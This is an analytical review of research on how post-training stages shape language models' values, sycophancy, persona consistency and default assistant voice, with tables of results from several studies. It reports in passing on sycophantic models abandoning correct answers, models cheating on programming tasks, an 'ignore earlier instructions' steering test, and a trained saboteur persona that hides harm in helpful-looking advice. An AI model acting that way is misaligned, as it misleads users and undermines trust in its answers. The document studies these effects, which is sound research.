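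The two studies are compatible if SFT determines the traits that its examples show and leaves other traits much as pretraining formed them. WildChat contains thousands of neutral answers, but an instruction dataset probably contains few framing problems. Tone and self-description should behave more like neutrality, because nearly every example is written in an assistant's tone and in many the assistant describes itself.

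### Preference training with and without a contrast in values

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. They conclude that this stage changed the models' values little or not at all. With UltraFeedback, however, support for climate action rose by 0.01 under DPO, 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO.

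They attribute the generally small changes to the preferred and rejected answers usually taking nearly the same stance. The answers differ mainly in length, tone or writing style, so the pairs contain little information about which stance to prefer. But tone and writing style are a large part of a voice, so standard preference data could change a model's voice considerably without changing its stances.

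To create a contrast in values, the team had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They labeled the supportive answers as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing answers as preferred in the other. The table shows how much the preferred stance on immigration gained in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| SFT data | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
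|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| WildChat | Opposition | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | Support | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Alpaca | Opposition | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.02 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values from SFT, DPO amplifies the preferred stance and SimPO has a modest effect. The WildChat rows fit this, but when Llama started from Alpaca and the data preferred opposition, PPO moved it further than DPO did. The published changes for Qwen 3 4B after Alpaca match Llama's in every digit, presumably by mistake, so they can't confirm this result.

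PPO's uneven effect may come from its reliance on the model's own answers. If a stance rarely appears in those answers, the reward has little to reinforce. Lochab and colleagues showed a similar problem for rare answers in group-based reinforcement learning. DPO towards support for immigration lowered the Alpaca model's probability of opposing it by 0.13, so that probability must have been at least 0.13 beforehand. In the WildChat model, no method lowered the probability of opposition by more than 0.03.

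The comparison of algorithms also varies optimization strength, because the team followed published recommendations for each method and so trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. DPO's larger effect after WildChat could come from its objective, its learning rate or both.

Preference training can replace a default that SFT taught. The WildChat model was almost always neutral on abortion. DPO lowered that neutrality by about 0.85 with either set of labels, and the model adopted whichever side was labeled as preferred. SFT defaults may survive standard preference training mostly because the preference pairs seldom contradict them.

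#### Varying the KL penalty

Bhatia and colleagues also varied the penalty coefficient β, the most direct test of optimization strength in these studies. With PPO, the model stayed near its SFT stances when β was large and could shift further when β was smaller. Only the penalty changed, so optimization strength affected the result. The reward still determined which stance gained, which fits the view that optimization amplifies a bias from the data or the reward.

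The DPO results are less clear. The paper says that a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference and a larger β permits stronger updates. Normally the reverse is true, since β has the same role in DPO's objective as in PPO's, and the claim also contradicts the paper's own description of PPO. It may be a wording error, but it could also hold in a short run, because a larger β makes DPO's initial gradients larger. The DPO test is therefore poor evidence about the direction of the effect.

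Varying the margin by which SimPO requires the preferred answer to beat the rejected one made little difference. SimPO has no reference model, and so no penalty for moving away from one, yet it changed the model's stances less than DPO did. Something else must therefore also limit change. It may be SimPO's low learning rate, or that its training signal weakens once the preferred answer wins by the required margin.

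### Training on mixed opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mix of opinions in the data more precisely. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, chose opposing answers. They reworded each question 25 times and built 11 datasets, across which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

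The team trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in five ways. All five began with SFT, and four added DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or both, in either order. GRPO, a group-based form of reinforcement learning, used eight answers to each prompt in this study. Every stage before the last used an even mix of opinions.

The agreement score is

A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ count the model's answers that match the first and second group's majority answers. Amplification is how much further A lies from 50% than the first group's share of the data does. If that share is 70% and A is 85%, amplification is 15 points. The table averages the published scores over three models and three pairs of groups.

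| Training | Amplification on questions in the training data | Amplification on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions in the training data, the models' answers were generally more one-sided than the data. On other questions, the models still moved towards the more common opinion, but the shift was smaller than the imbalance in the data.

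The SFT result may only appear to contradict the theory that imitation reproduces the proportions in the data, because A counts just the model's most probable answer. A model that gives the first group's answer a probability of exactly 70% on every question would score 100%.

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full probabilities and still found amplification, though less of it, especially after SFT. This measure can also exaggerate amplification when the two groups barely differ. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of the other answer yes, and a model trained on a 70:30 dataset matches it by answering yes with a probability of 0.7. Its distance is 0.15 from the first group and 0.25 from the second. The score is 0.5 plus the difference between those distances divided by twice the gap between the groups, or 0.5 + 0.10/0.20 = 1, even though the model only matched its data. The study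 therefore doesn't establish that SFT goes beyond the proportions in its data. Still, if a chatbot always gives its most probable answer, users see only the voice with a 70% share.

The models' confidence is more informative about the later stages. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0, where a model spreads its probability evenly over the options, to 1, where it puts all its probability on one option. After training on an even mix, confidence on the training questions was below 0.25 with SFT alone, about 0.7 with SFT and DPO, and over 0.9 with SFT, DPO and GRPO. Agreement with the two groups could be similar in all three cases. The later training had made the models more confident in their answer to each question without making them favour either group overall.

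This fits Lochab and colleagues' simulation, in which an arbitrary answer won. It is further evidence that optimization strength alone wouldn't lead many developers' models to the same assistant persona. However, the effect of GRPO varied by model. After SFT and GRPO on an even mix, confidence was about 0.26 in Qwen 3 and nearly 1 in OLMo 2.

Liu and colleagues also tested how hard it is to remove an opinion that a model has already learned. They began with 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT brought every version to 50% when the new data contained between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. DPO on an even mix left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach 50%. When GRPO followed DPO, four of the 11 versions did not reach 50% with any mix.

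SFT's advantage here may come from stronger optimization, because its learning rate was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO. The resistance to GRPO has a different explanation, since the team used no KL penalty. If all eight sampled answers choose the same option, their rewards hardly differ and training has little to reinforce. The same could happen with an assistant that has a strong default voice, even if the reward favoured staying in character.

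### Traits already present after SFT

Academic experiments use far less training than commercial models receive, so their results might not hold in a full production run. To check this, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with pretrained versions that received only SFT on the usual Gemini data. The production models had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

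The SFT-only and production models had very similar scores on ethical dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers and cheating on a programming task. They also behaved similarly on 50,000 prompts from real users. The researchers attribute most of these properties to pretraining and SFT together, and don't extend the claim to other model families or future versions of Gemini. The comparison suggests the training stages after SFT changed these traits little, but it can't separate the effect of the SFT data's content from the effect of the amount of SFT.

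Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion about sycophancy in SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They tested whether models abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' stated opinions, and validated users who asked for personal advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

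This contrasts with the earlier finding that the rate of sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B more than doubled after DPO. Much of the difference is probably due to the choice of test. On Yang and colleagues' opinion test, Olmo 3 already agreed with the user 79.6% of the time after SFT, so the rate could not have doubled. The largest rise after SFT came from RLVR, which increased agreement from 81.8% to 93.5%.

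To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues extracted a direction for sycophancy from each model's activations and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. The average example scored about the same in SFT and preference data for SmolLM3, higher in SFT data for Tülu 3, and higher in preference data for Olmo 3. But the four highest-scoring datasets in each family all came from SFT, and SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

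Yang and colleagues conclude that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT. But exposure depends on both the content of the data and the amount of training, so measuring it can't separate the two explanations of reversion. Counting examples also understates the influence of DPO, which trains a model on the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones did. The team acknowledges that these scores don't prove causation, and that proving it would require retraining the models without the suspect data.

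SFT datasets that involve personas tended to score higher on the sycophancy direction than others. The high-scoring datasets contain many cheerful words, such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect a cheerful tone. This is a simpler explanation than persona-diverse data making a model sycophantic. The word "persona" also often describes only who is asking, as in the Olmo 3 data.

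A follow-up post by Google DeepMind reports that trying to remove a trait by filtering out the SFT examples that display it often works surprisingly poorly. This is evidence against the simplest data explanation, in which a model learns a trait only from examples that visibly contain it.

Liu and colleagues' work suggests one possible reason. They had partisan versions of Llama 3.1 8B answer questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, then trained smaller models on those answers. In every combination they tested, the smaller models moved towards their teacher's opinions, although the training data contained no opinion questions. If the assistant's traits spread in the same way, deleting phrases such as "As an AI" wouldn't remove them as long as the same models wrote the answers. Counting the visible voices in a dataset would also underestimate how homogeneous it is.

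### The chat template as a third factor

Chat models receive text in a template, a set of markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether these markers themselves make answers less varied. They gave five finished chat models the same instructions with and without the template, using the same sampling settings. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons.

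On one set of short stories to complete, Llama 3 8B's answers scored 0.19 for variety in meaning with the template and 0.38 without it, while Qwen 2.5 7B's scored 0.18 and 0.37. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so post-training had not destroyed the missing variety. Replacing the template with meaningless markers, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", also gave less variety than using no format.

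Some of the extra variety may have come from worse answers. When Yun and colleagues left out the template in a model trained with it, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 39% to 24%. They therefore also trained the same base model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the same SFT data with no template. That model got 44% of the problems right, and its answers were more varied than the template-trained model's on eight of nine tasks, though the gain was small on two of the three story tasks. This is good evidence that the template contributes to the narrowing, because the data and the training procedure stayed the same.

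The chat template probably works as a cue. In the training data, the marker that opens the assistant's turn always comes before an answer in the assistant's voice, so the model learns to produce that voice after the marker. This adds to the homogeneity explanation by identifying what cues the single voice. It also fits the observation that Claude, without the chat format, continued a request for a cat poem as part of a programming file. Choosing at random among several chat templates made little difference to variety, as one would expect if the assistant's voice followed all of them.

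Yun and colleagues' result suggests a reason that personas fade, although they didn't test personas. The instruction to be Lestat appears once, at the start, while the marker that cues the assistant's turn appears in every exchange, or 102 times in 102 rounds. If this repetition matters, training examples in which other characters speak after the same marker should weaken the effect. Adding unformatted text would probably not be enough, because variety with the template barely improved when Yun and colleagues made such text a third of the training data.

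### Whether an instruction can override the default

One of Liu and colleagues' tests comes closer to a persona prompt. They told versions of Llama 3.1 8B to ignore earlier instructions and choose the answer of the party the model agreed with less. Of the answers that matched the model's favoured party, the flip rate is the share that switched to the other party's answer. The table groups the models by their leaning after the first round of SFT and after the last stage of training. "Neutral" means agreement with Democrats was between 40% and 60%.

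| Leaning after first SFT | Leaning after last stage | Flip rate, two stages | Flip rate, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 58% | 38% |
| Republican | Neutral | 7% | 1% |
| Democratic | Neutral | 5% | 4% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 39% | 54% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 14% | 11% |
| Neutral | Republican | 10% | 15% |
| Republican | Republican | 2% | 1% |

Among models that ended up neutral, the effect of the instruction depended heavily on the first SFT data. After two stages of training, the instruction flipped 58% of answers in models that had been neutral from the start, but only 5–7% in models that had started out partisan. One-sided early data therefore seem to make a model less responsive to instructions, even after later training has removed the visible bias. Of these experiments, this one best supports the homogeneity explanation.

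The support is still limited. A model may change its answer easily because it has learned to follow instructions about whose view to give, or because it is unsure. The mixed data contained no such instructions, and SFT on an even mix leaves a model with low confidence, so uncertainty could explain much of the result. The test also used single multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether a persona would last through a conversation.

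Another test suggests that later training can suppress an early default without erasing it. Liu and colleagues took models trained in two stages and partly undid the weight changes from the last stage. This flipped 48–59% of answers in models whose last stage had reversed their party leaning, but at most 1% in models whose last stage had kept the original leaning. A persona added late in training might be similarly fragile if the default assistant remains in the model.

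An experiment can test whether varied data teach a model to keep a requested voice only if the training prompts specify that voice, as they do in experiments that compare SFT and RLVR with and without personas.

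## Experiments with many personas in the training data

Dong and colleagues describe post-trained models as fluent at being an assistant but poor at being anything else. An obvious remedy is to train them as other characters too, but personas can vary in the training data in three ways. The prompts may vary, so that one example assigns the role of a chef and the next that of a detective. The answers may vary in voice, whatever the prompts ask for. Or both may vary together, so that the chef's prompt comes with a chef's answer. Models can learn to link the persona instruction to the voice of the answer only from this third kind of data.

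### SFT and RLVR with and without personas

Oh and colleagues' experiment behind PerMix-RLVR, the method they propose, comes closest to separating the effect of the training method from that of the personas in the data. Every run began with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used the same training problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. In SFT, the model imitated the dataset's worked solutions. In RLVR, it wrote eight solutions of its own to each problem, and a program rewarded those with the right final answer. Each method had a run with plain problems and a run in which a system prompt assigned one of 25 personas at random, such as a farmer, an anxious person or Harry Potter.

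The researchers then tested the models on PersonaGym, a benchmark in which a model answers questions in an assigned role. They used 16 personas that did not appear in training. Their main measure, persona consistency, is a score from 1 to 5 for whether the model keeps its assigned identity or falls back on generic assistant behaviour. The starting model scored 3.19.

| Persona consistency | No personas in training | Personas in training |
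|---|---|---|
| SFT on the standard solutions | 2.53 | 2.88 |
| RLVR | 3.06 | 3.41 |

Adding personas raised the score by 0.35 with either method, and RLVR scored 0.53 higher than SFT with or without personas. Without personas, mathematics training with either method left the model worse at keeping a character than before training, even though the problems are unrelated to role-play. Of the four runs, only RLVR with personas scored higher than the starting model.

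In another SFT run, the model trained on solutions that GPT-5-mini had rewritten in the voice of the assigned persona. It scored 3.31, which is 0.43 higher than the SFT run with persona prompts and standard solutions. Persona prompts alone reduced the damage from SFT, and adding matching answers raised the score above its pre-SFT level.

These differences are based on few ratings. All the published PersonaGym scores are multiples of 1/32, to within rounding, which suggests that each one averages 32 whole-number ratings, one from each of two judge models for each of the 16 personas. If so, adding personas changed the sum of the ratings by 11 points, and RLVR with personas beat SFT on rewritten solutions by three. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and the exact match between the two persona effects is probably luck.

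The results on PersonaGym's other measures are less clear. One of them rates linguistic habits such as tone and jargon, which is closer to voice than persona consistency is. Without personas, RLVR lowered this score more than SFT did, from 2.44 for the starting model to 2.13, compared with 2.31 for SFT. Adding personas brought RLVR back to 2.44 and SFT to 2.41, but the rewritten solutions produced only 2.25. Averaged over all five measures, adding personas gained 0.11 under SFT and 0.08 under RLVR, so the direction of the effect is more consistent than its size.

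### Why the gap between SFT and RLVR doesn't measure strength

The table's columns are a fair but partial test of whether homogeneous data explains reversion. The rows don't isolate optimization strength, because they compare training objectives, and the same objective can be optimized weakly or strongly. No run changed only the number of steps or only the KL penalty, and the published settings omit the penalty's coefficient. SFT went through the problems three times and RLVR once, with different batch sizes, so it isn't clear which method trained the model harder.

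The gap is more likely due to whose text the model learned from. SFT trained the model to imitate terse solutions that it had not written, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83.5% to 75.8%. RLVR reinforced the model's own solutions, so it was less likely to change how the model writes. When the prompt assigned a persona, the model also wrote those solutions while trying to play that persona.

Oh and colleagues' experiments with distillation, in which a small model imitates a larger one, support this interpretation. They trained the same Llama model on answers from three larger models. In the persona runs, the larger model also received the persona prompt.

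| Model that wrote the answers | Consistency, no personas | Consistency, personas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.72 | 3.09 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.12 | 3.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.06 | 2.97 |

Without personas, imitation produced values from 2.53 to 3.12, depending on who wrote the answers, and the top of that range is slightly above RLVR's 3.06. The distillation runs did less harm than the SFT runs despite using twice the learning rate. These results suggest that the content of the answers is the main cause, and they don't fit the idea that imitation is simply a harsher method than reinforcement.

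The distillation runs also weaken the case for personas as a general remedy. Persona-conditioned answers helped a lot when Llama wrote them, but ratings dropped slightly, by only two or three points, when Qwen or Gemma did. The larger models may differ in how fully they play a role, which the paper doesn't measure, or Llama's plain answers may have done the most damage and so left the most room for improvement.

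Another limit is that all of these runs started from a model that already had an assistant persona, because Meta had fully post-trained it. The results can therefore show whether a few more passes of mathematics training weaken or preserve an existing ability to play characters, but not whether persona-diverse data would have kept a strong default from forming. To test that, researchers would have to run the same comparison from a base model.

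### Keeping a character's voice without its limits

In one test problem, the model had to find the distance between two points on a grid, with a system prompt telling it to be a kindergartener. The starting model replied, "My teacher only taught me numbers 1 to 10." After SFT on the standard solutions, the model gave a correct but impersonal derivation. After SFT on the rewritten solutions, it began "I like counting! I'll count the steps," then applied the distance formula and simplified the square root of 117. Oh and colleagues present this last answer as much stronger persona fidelity, although everything after the childlike opening is beyond a kindergartener's ability.

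The accuracy figures show the same problem. Oh and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, under each of the 16 test personas. Adding personas to RLVR raised the lowest accuracy from 34.0% to 41.0%, which they count as a gain in robustness. But the 16 include the kindergartener and a character whose prompt calls it "dumb and lazy", so both must have solved at least 41% of the problems. We would expect this from applying the correctness filter to characters who are supposed to make mistakes. After SFT on the rewritten solutions, the lowest accuracy was 24.8%, which they treat as a weakness, though a faithful kindergartener should score even lower.

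PerMix-RLVR may therefore work better for a mathematics tutor with a distinctive personality than for a simulated pupil. PersonaGym's consistency score doesn't capture this difference, because it depends mostly on what the model says about itself when asked.

### The comparison of released model families

Before these experiments, Oh and colleagues compared released models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They divided each model's lowest accuracy under any persona by its highest, so a ratio of 1 means the persona makes no difference. On MATH500, the ratio ran from 0.88 to 0.97 for Qwen, from 0.50 to 0.93 for Llama and from 0.50 to 0.92 for Gemma. They suggest that Qwen is more stable because of RLVR, which Llama's post-training didn't include.

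The comparison is too loose to support that. Of the five Qwen models, only the largest was trained directly with RLVR, and the other four learned by imitating bigger Qwen models. The ratio also tends to rise with size, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93 without RLVR. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the ratios, since the smallest Qwen model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama solve roughly similar shares of the problems but have ratios of 0.88 and 0.71. Still, the families differ in nearly every part of their training.

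Oh and colleagues say they meant this comparison only to reveal broad patterns, which they would then check with controlled runs. Those runs don't support a special role for RLVR. RLVR without personas raised the ratio on MATH500 from 0.62 to 0.68, while SFT without personas raised it to 0.81. On easy programming problems, RLVR lowered the ratio slightly.

### Persona prompts with answers that ignore them

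In Oh and colleagues' experiments, SFT on single-voice standard solutions scored 2.88 for consistency with persona prompts and 2.53 without them. This result conflicts with the theory of imitation, which predicts that persona prompts with single-voice answers are worse than no persona prompts.

Training did make the model's accuracy in mathematics depend less on the persona. Accuracy on MATH500 varied by 2.3 percentage points across the 16 personas, compared with 6.9 points after SFT without personas. This does not explain why the impersonal style of the solutions spread less to the model's answers on PersonaGym, where most questions are about other subjects.

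In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to show a habit, such as mentioning goblins, under one system prompt, then measured how far the habit spread to other prompts. Across 15 training prompts and four habits, the habit spread further when the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default persona. The correlation between the distance from the default and how well the habit stayed confined to its training prompt was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The researchers conclude that all of a model's personas share a default persona, so a change to the default affects every persona.

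On this account, training on impersonal solutions to plain problems changes the shared default, while training on the same solutions under a farmer's or a chef's prompt changes mostly the farmer or the chef. Persona prompts would then limit changes to other characters even when the answers aren't written in character. This is a plausible explanation of the 0.35 gain, but Zhao and colleagues trained under one prompt at a time, and a habit that appears under 25 different prompts may still spread widely.

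Their other experiments show how such data can also do harm. They used 8,000 ordinary web texts to train the model to respond to a prompt for a character called Playful Mentor exactly as it would with no system prompt. This nearly merged the mentor with the default persona, reducing the distance between their average activations from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Habits that the model later learned as the mentor then spread much more to other prompts. In one test, the rate of cheating on programming tasks had been 18.5 percentage points higher under the mentor's prompt than under other prompts, but the training removed this gap. Datasets in which personas appear only in the prompts, as in some of the Olmo 3 data, could have a similar effect if the model treats those personas as its own roles rather than as descriptions of the user.

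### Varied answers without a persona instruction

Springer and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that variety among the answers matters by itself. They fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories from the same collection. According to the collection's own labels, some sets contained 5, 14 or 48 topics and others 8, 12 or 23 personas. A judge model labelled the stories that the trained models wrote. After ordinary SFT, the fewer topics or personas the training stories had, the fewer the model produced. The number of examples stayed the same, so the effect comes from homogeneity, not the amount of training.

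One training method labels texts by content from pretraining onwards and leaves the labels out of the fine-tuning loss. The labels are short tags for details such as topic or location, and when the model is used, it writes its own tags before it answers. Models trained this way produced almost the same variety of personas no matter how few personas the fine-tuning stories contained.

In a larger test on stories that open with "Once upon a time", the base model had a variety score of 8.56. Ordinary SFT reduced it to 6.88, while the method with tags kept it at 8.30, avoiding about 85% of that drop. Accuracy on standard knowledge and reasoning tests stayed about the same.

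When the same model answered without writing tags first, its score dropped to 7.01. The variety had survived training, but the model used it only after writing tags that specified a particular kind of story. The full gain also required pretraining with tags. Adding them only at the fine-tuning stage gave a 1-billion-parameter model a score of 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary SFT. Developers therefore can't get the full gain from a model they have already pretrained without tags. The model chose its own tags in these tests, so the results don't show whether it would follow a persona that a user chose.

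*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) mainly rewrites the user's side of existing conversations in the style of synthetic people, such as someone who types in lower case and uses slang. A smaller experiment varied the assistant's voice. It kept the rewritten user messages fixed and generated the assistant's replies in three ways: with no system prompt, with a description of the user, or with a description of the user plus one of 12 assistant styles, such as compact expert prose or the manner of a relaxed and knowledgeable friend. The training examples left these instructions out, so a model trained on them saw only the messages and the replies.

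They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B on 100,000 conversations of each kind, using the same settings. Then they gave each model 300 new requests, each reworded in the voices of 12 different users. Style variety is the average distance in style between a model's 12 replies to the same request. Formality tracking is the correlation between the formality of the user's message and that of the reply.

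| Replies in the training data written with | Style variety, Llama | Style variety, Apertus | Formality tracking, Llama | Formality tracking, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Description of the user | 0.293 | 0.380 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Description of the user and an assistant style | 0.313 | 0.275 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

With the amount of training held constant, training on more varied replies increased the variety of the finished models' replies by about half for Llama and doubled it for Apertus. This supports the homogeneity explanation, at least for the assistant's own manner. But the 12 assistant styles added little variety for Llama and reduced it for Apertus, so adding more named voices doesn't guarantee more varied replies. One reason may be that the styles were used unevenly, since two of the 12 accounted for 43% of the conversations that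 used them in the released data.

The models with the least varied replies tracked users' formality most closely, so some of the added variety was not an adjustment to formality. Llama did, however, match users' message length and emoji use best after training with the assistant styles. Each result comes from a single training run. The models were never asked to be anyone other than the assistant, so the results are evidence about how narrow the default persona is, and only indirect evidence about reversion.

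### Linking the instruction to the answer

Training data in which the answer depends on the prompt have worked best in these experiments, and a second test by Doan and colleagues supports this. They trained an Apertus base model on several versions of about 80,000 conversations. Restyling the users' messages while keeping the original replies lowered the model's score on a test of following precise instructions from 67.9% to 64.1%. With new replies written for the restyled messages, the score was 69.7%. Models trained on this matched version also adapted more to the user than models trained on the original conversations. For example, the correlation between the user's emoji use and the model's was 0.39 instead of 0.13. The new replies also had different authors from the original ones, which may account for part of the improvement.

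Zhao and colleagues found a stronger effect with their goblin habit. After they trained Qwen3 4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under other prompts. They then repeated the training but added the original model's normal answers to requests without a system prompt. This time, goblins appeared in 62.7% of answers under the training prompt and in only 4.0% under the others. The goblin examples were the same, but the contrast with normal answers taught the model when to mention goblins, and this generalized to prompts that appeared in neither set.

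The default assistant's voice may well spread to other characters in the same way, because ordinary post-training data rarely include contrasting examples. If so, a modest number of examples that pair a persona prompt with an answer in that persona's voice could confine the assistant's voice to prompts that call for it. However, a taste for goblins is much simpler than a voice, and this experiment didn't test whether a model could stay in character through a conversation.

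In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) built the link into training on a larger scale. Their data come from more than 40 sources and cover more than 90 tasks. The data include one person's answers to an opinion survey, poems in a given form and random draws from a numerical distribution. A training sequence usually begins with a description of the task, followed by several examples from the same source in random order. The loss counts only the outputs, such as the person's answers.

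The model predicts the first answer from the description alone, so it minimizes its loss by spreading probability over everything such a person might plausibly say. For each later answer, it can also use the earlier ones, so it should narrow its predictions to fit this particular person. This training rewards a model for being exactly as certain as the context justifies. The researchers trained the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B for one pass through the data.

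They call this kind of adaptation in-context steerability. The usual chat versions of the three models had lost some of it. They were less accurate than the base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, the chat versions improved more often than they got worse. The table shows how well the models predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey from each person's earlier answers. Spectrum Tuning didn't use this survey in training.

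| | Base model | Chat version | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, correct answers | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loss | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3 14B, correct answers | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, loss | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, loss | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.42 |

The chat versions choose the right answer nearly as often as the base models do, but in Gemma and Qwen their loss is much higher because they assign far too much probability to their wrong answers. Post-training therefore seems to have done more damage to the models' estimates of how people differ than to their best guess about any one person. Llama's chat version shows little of this damage, so the effect depends on how a model is post-trained.

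Spectrum Tuning generally matched the base models and sometimes beat them. On the multiple-choice tasks it hadn't trained on, its loss was lower than the base model's in 14 of 15 comparisons. Its accuracy matched the base model's in ten, was higher in three and was lower in two. On free-text tasks, it matched the base model in 28 of 33 comparisons.

When training starts from a base model, there is little lost ability to restore, so matching the base model is a modest result. Applying the same training to the chat versions was a more relevant test. Averaged over models and tasks, with Spectrum Tuning's normal result set to 1, the chat versions' multiple-choice loss fell from 2.62 to 1.08, compared with 1.19 for the base models. About 39,000 sequences were enough to undo most of the damage, which suggests that post-training had suppressed the ability rather than destroyed it.

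It is less certain that variety in the data caused the improvement. Sorensen and colleagues also trained base models on 3,900 sequences from tasks with one right answer and, separately, on 3,900 from their varied data, all in the same format. The multiple-choice loss was 1.03 in both cases. The varied data did help models match the spread of human opinion and produce more distinct valid answers, about 22 out of 100 attempts compared with 13. The format may matter more for adapting to the context, since each sequence shows that earlier text predicts what comes next. The format also replaces the roles of system, user and assistant with description, input and output, which removes the marker that normally cues the assistant's voice.

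Dierking and colleagues tested how optimization strength affects steerability by training GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The training deliberately favoured one side of a cultural difference, such as individual choice over the interests of the group. At intervals, they told each model to answer from each side in turn. Initially, the models were easy to steer to either side. With more training steps, they became steadily worse at taking the side that training opposed, including on topics absent from the training questions. In RLHF and DPO, a weaker penalty for diverging from the starting model had the same effect when the number of steps was the same.

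This is good evidence that stronger optimization can make a model less responsive to instructions to adopt another persona. It fits the view that optimization strength amplifies a tilt in the data, because the data in every run favoured one side. The timing also suggests that this loss of responsiveness involves more than learning a new default. Under SFT, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, but their ability to argue for the other side in their own words declined later.

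Dierking and colleagues then looked at why steering failed. Mostly, the models could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the requested perspective. In a small share of failures, they could identify the right answer but didn't give it. Further training on recognizing the right answer, with no examples of adopting a perspective, restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly unchanged. This ability to match answers to instructions therefore seems partly separate from the default, and developers could restore it without giving up the assistant they want. The tests used single questions about values, so it is unknown whether the restored ability would last through 100 rounds of conversation.

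## Character training: replacing the default persona

Character training changes the default assistant, whereas Dierking and colleagues left it mostly as it was and made models easier to steer again. Developers decide how the assistant should sound and what it should care about, then train the model until it answers that way without being instructed to. If models revert to whichever character post-training made the default, a model with a new default should revert to the new one.

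Anthropic added character training to its post-training with Claude 3. According to *Claude's Character* (2024), Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of traits, such as a readiness to disagree with unethical or mistaken views. Claude wrote user messages relevant to each trait, answered each message in several ways and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic then trained a preference model on the rankings. Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, describes the goal as a "stable, base persona" and adds that much of the work is controlling specific language in the training data, such as removing "Certainly".

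### How Open Character Training works

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They started from the finished chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and trained each one separately into 11 personas. These include a sarcastic assistant, a poetic one, a loving one and a saboteur that hides harm in helpful-looking advice.

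The researchers first wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. The constitution for the humorous persona includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The next step is DPO. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of questions in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The model being trained answers the same questions without that prompt. DPO then treats the in-character answers as preferred and the default answers as rejected. Unlike the standard preference pairs that Bhatia and colleagues studied, these pairs directly contrast the new character with the old default.

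In the last step, the model writes its own data for SFT. It writes 10,000 answers to ten prompts about itself, one of which asks for a long encyclopaedia-style biography. In one biography, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model also generates 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both sides as the same persona. It then trains on these 12,000 transcripts once, in 375 steps with a batch size of 32.

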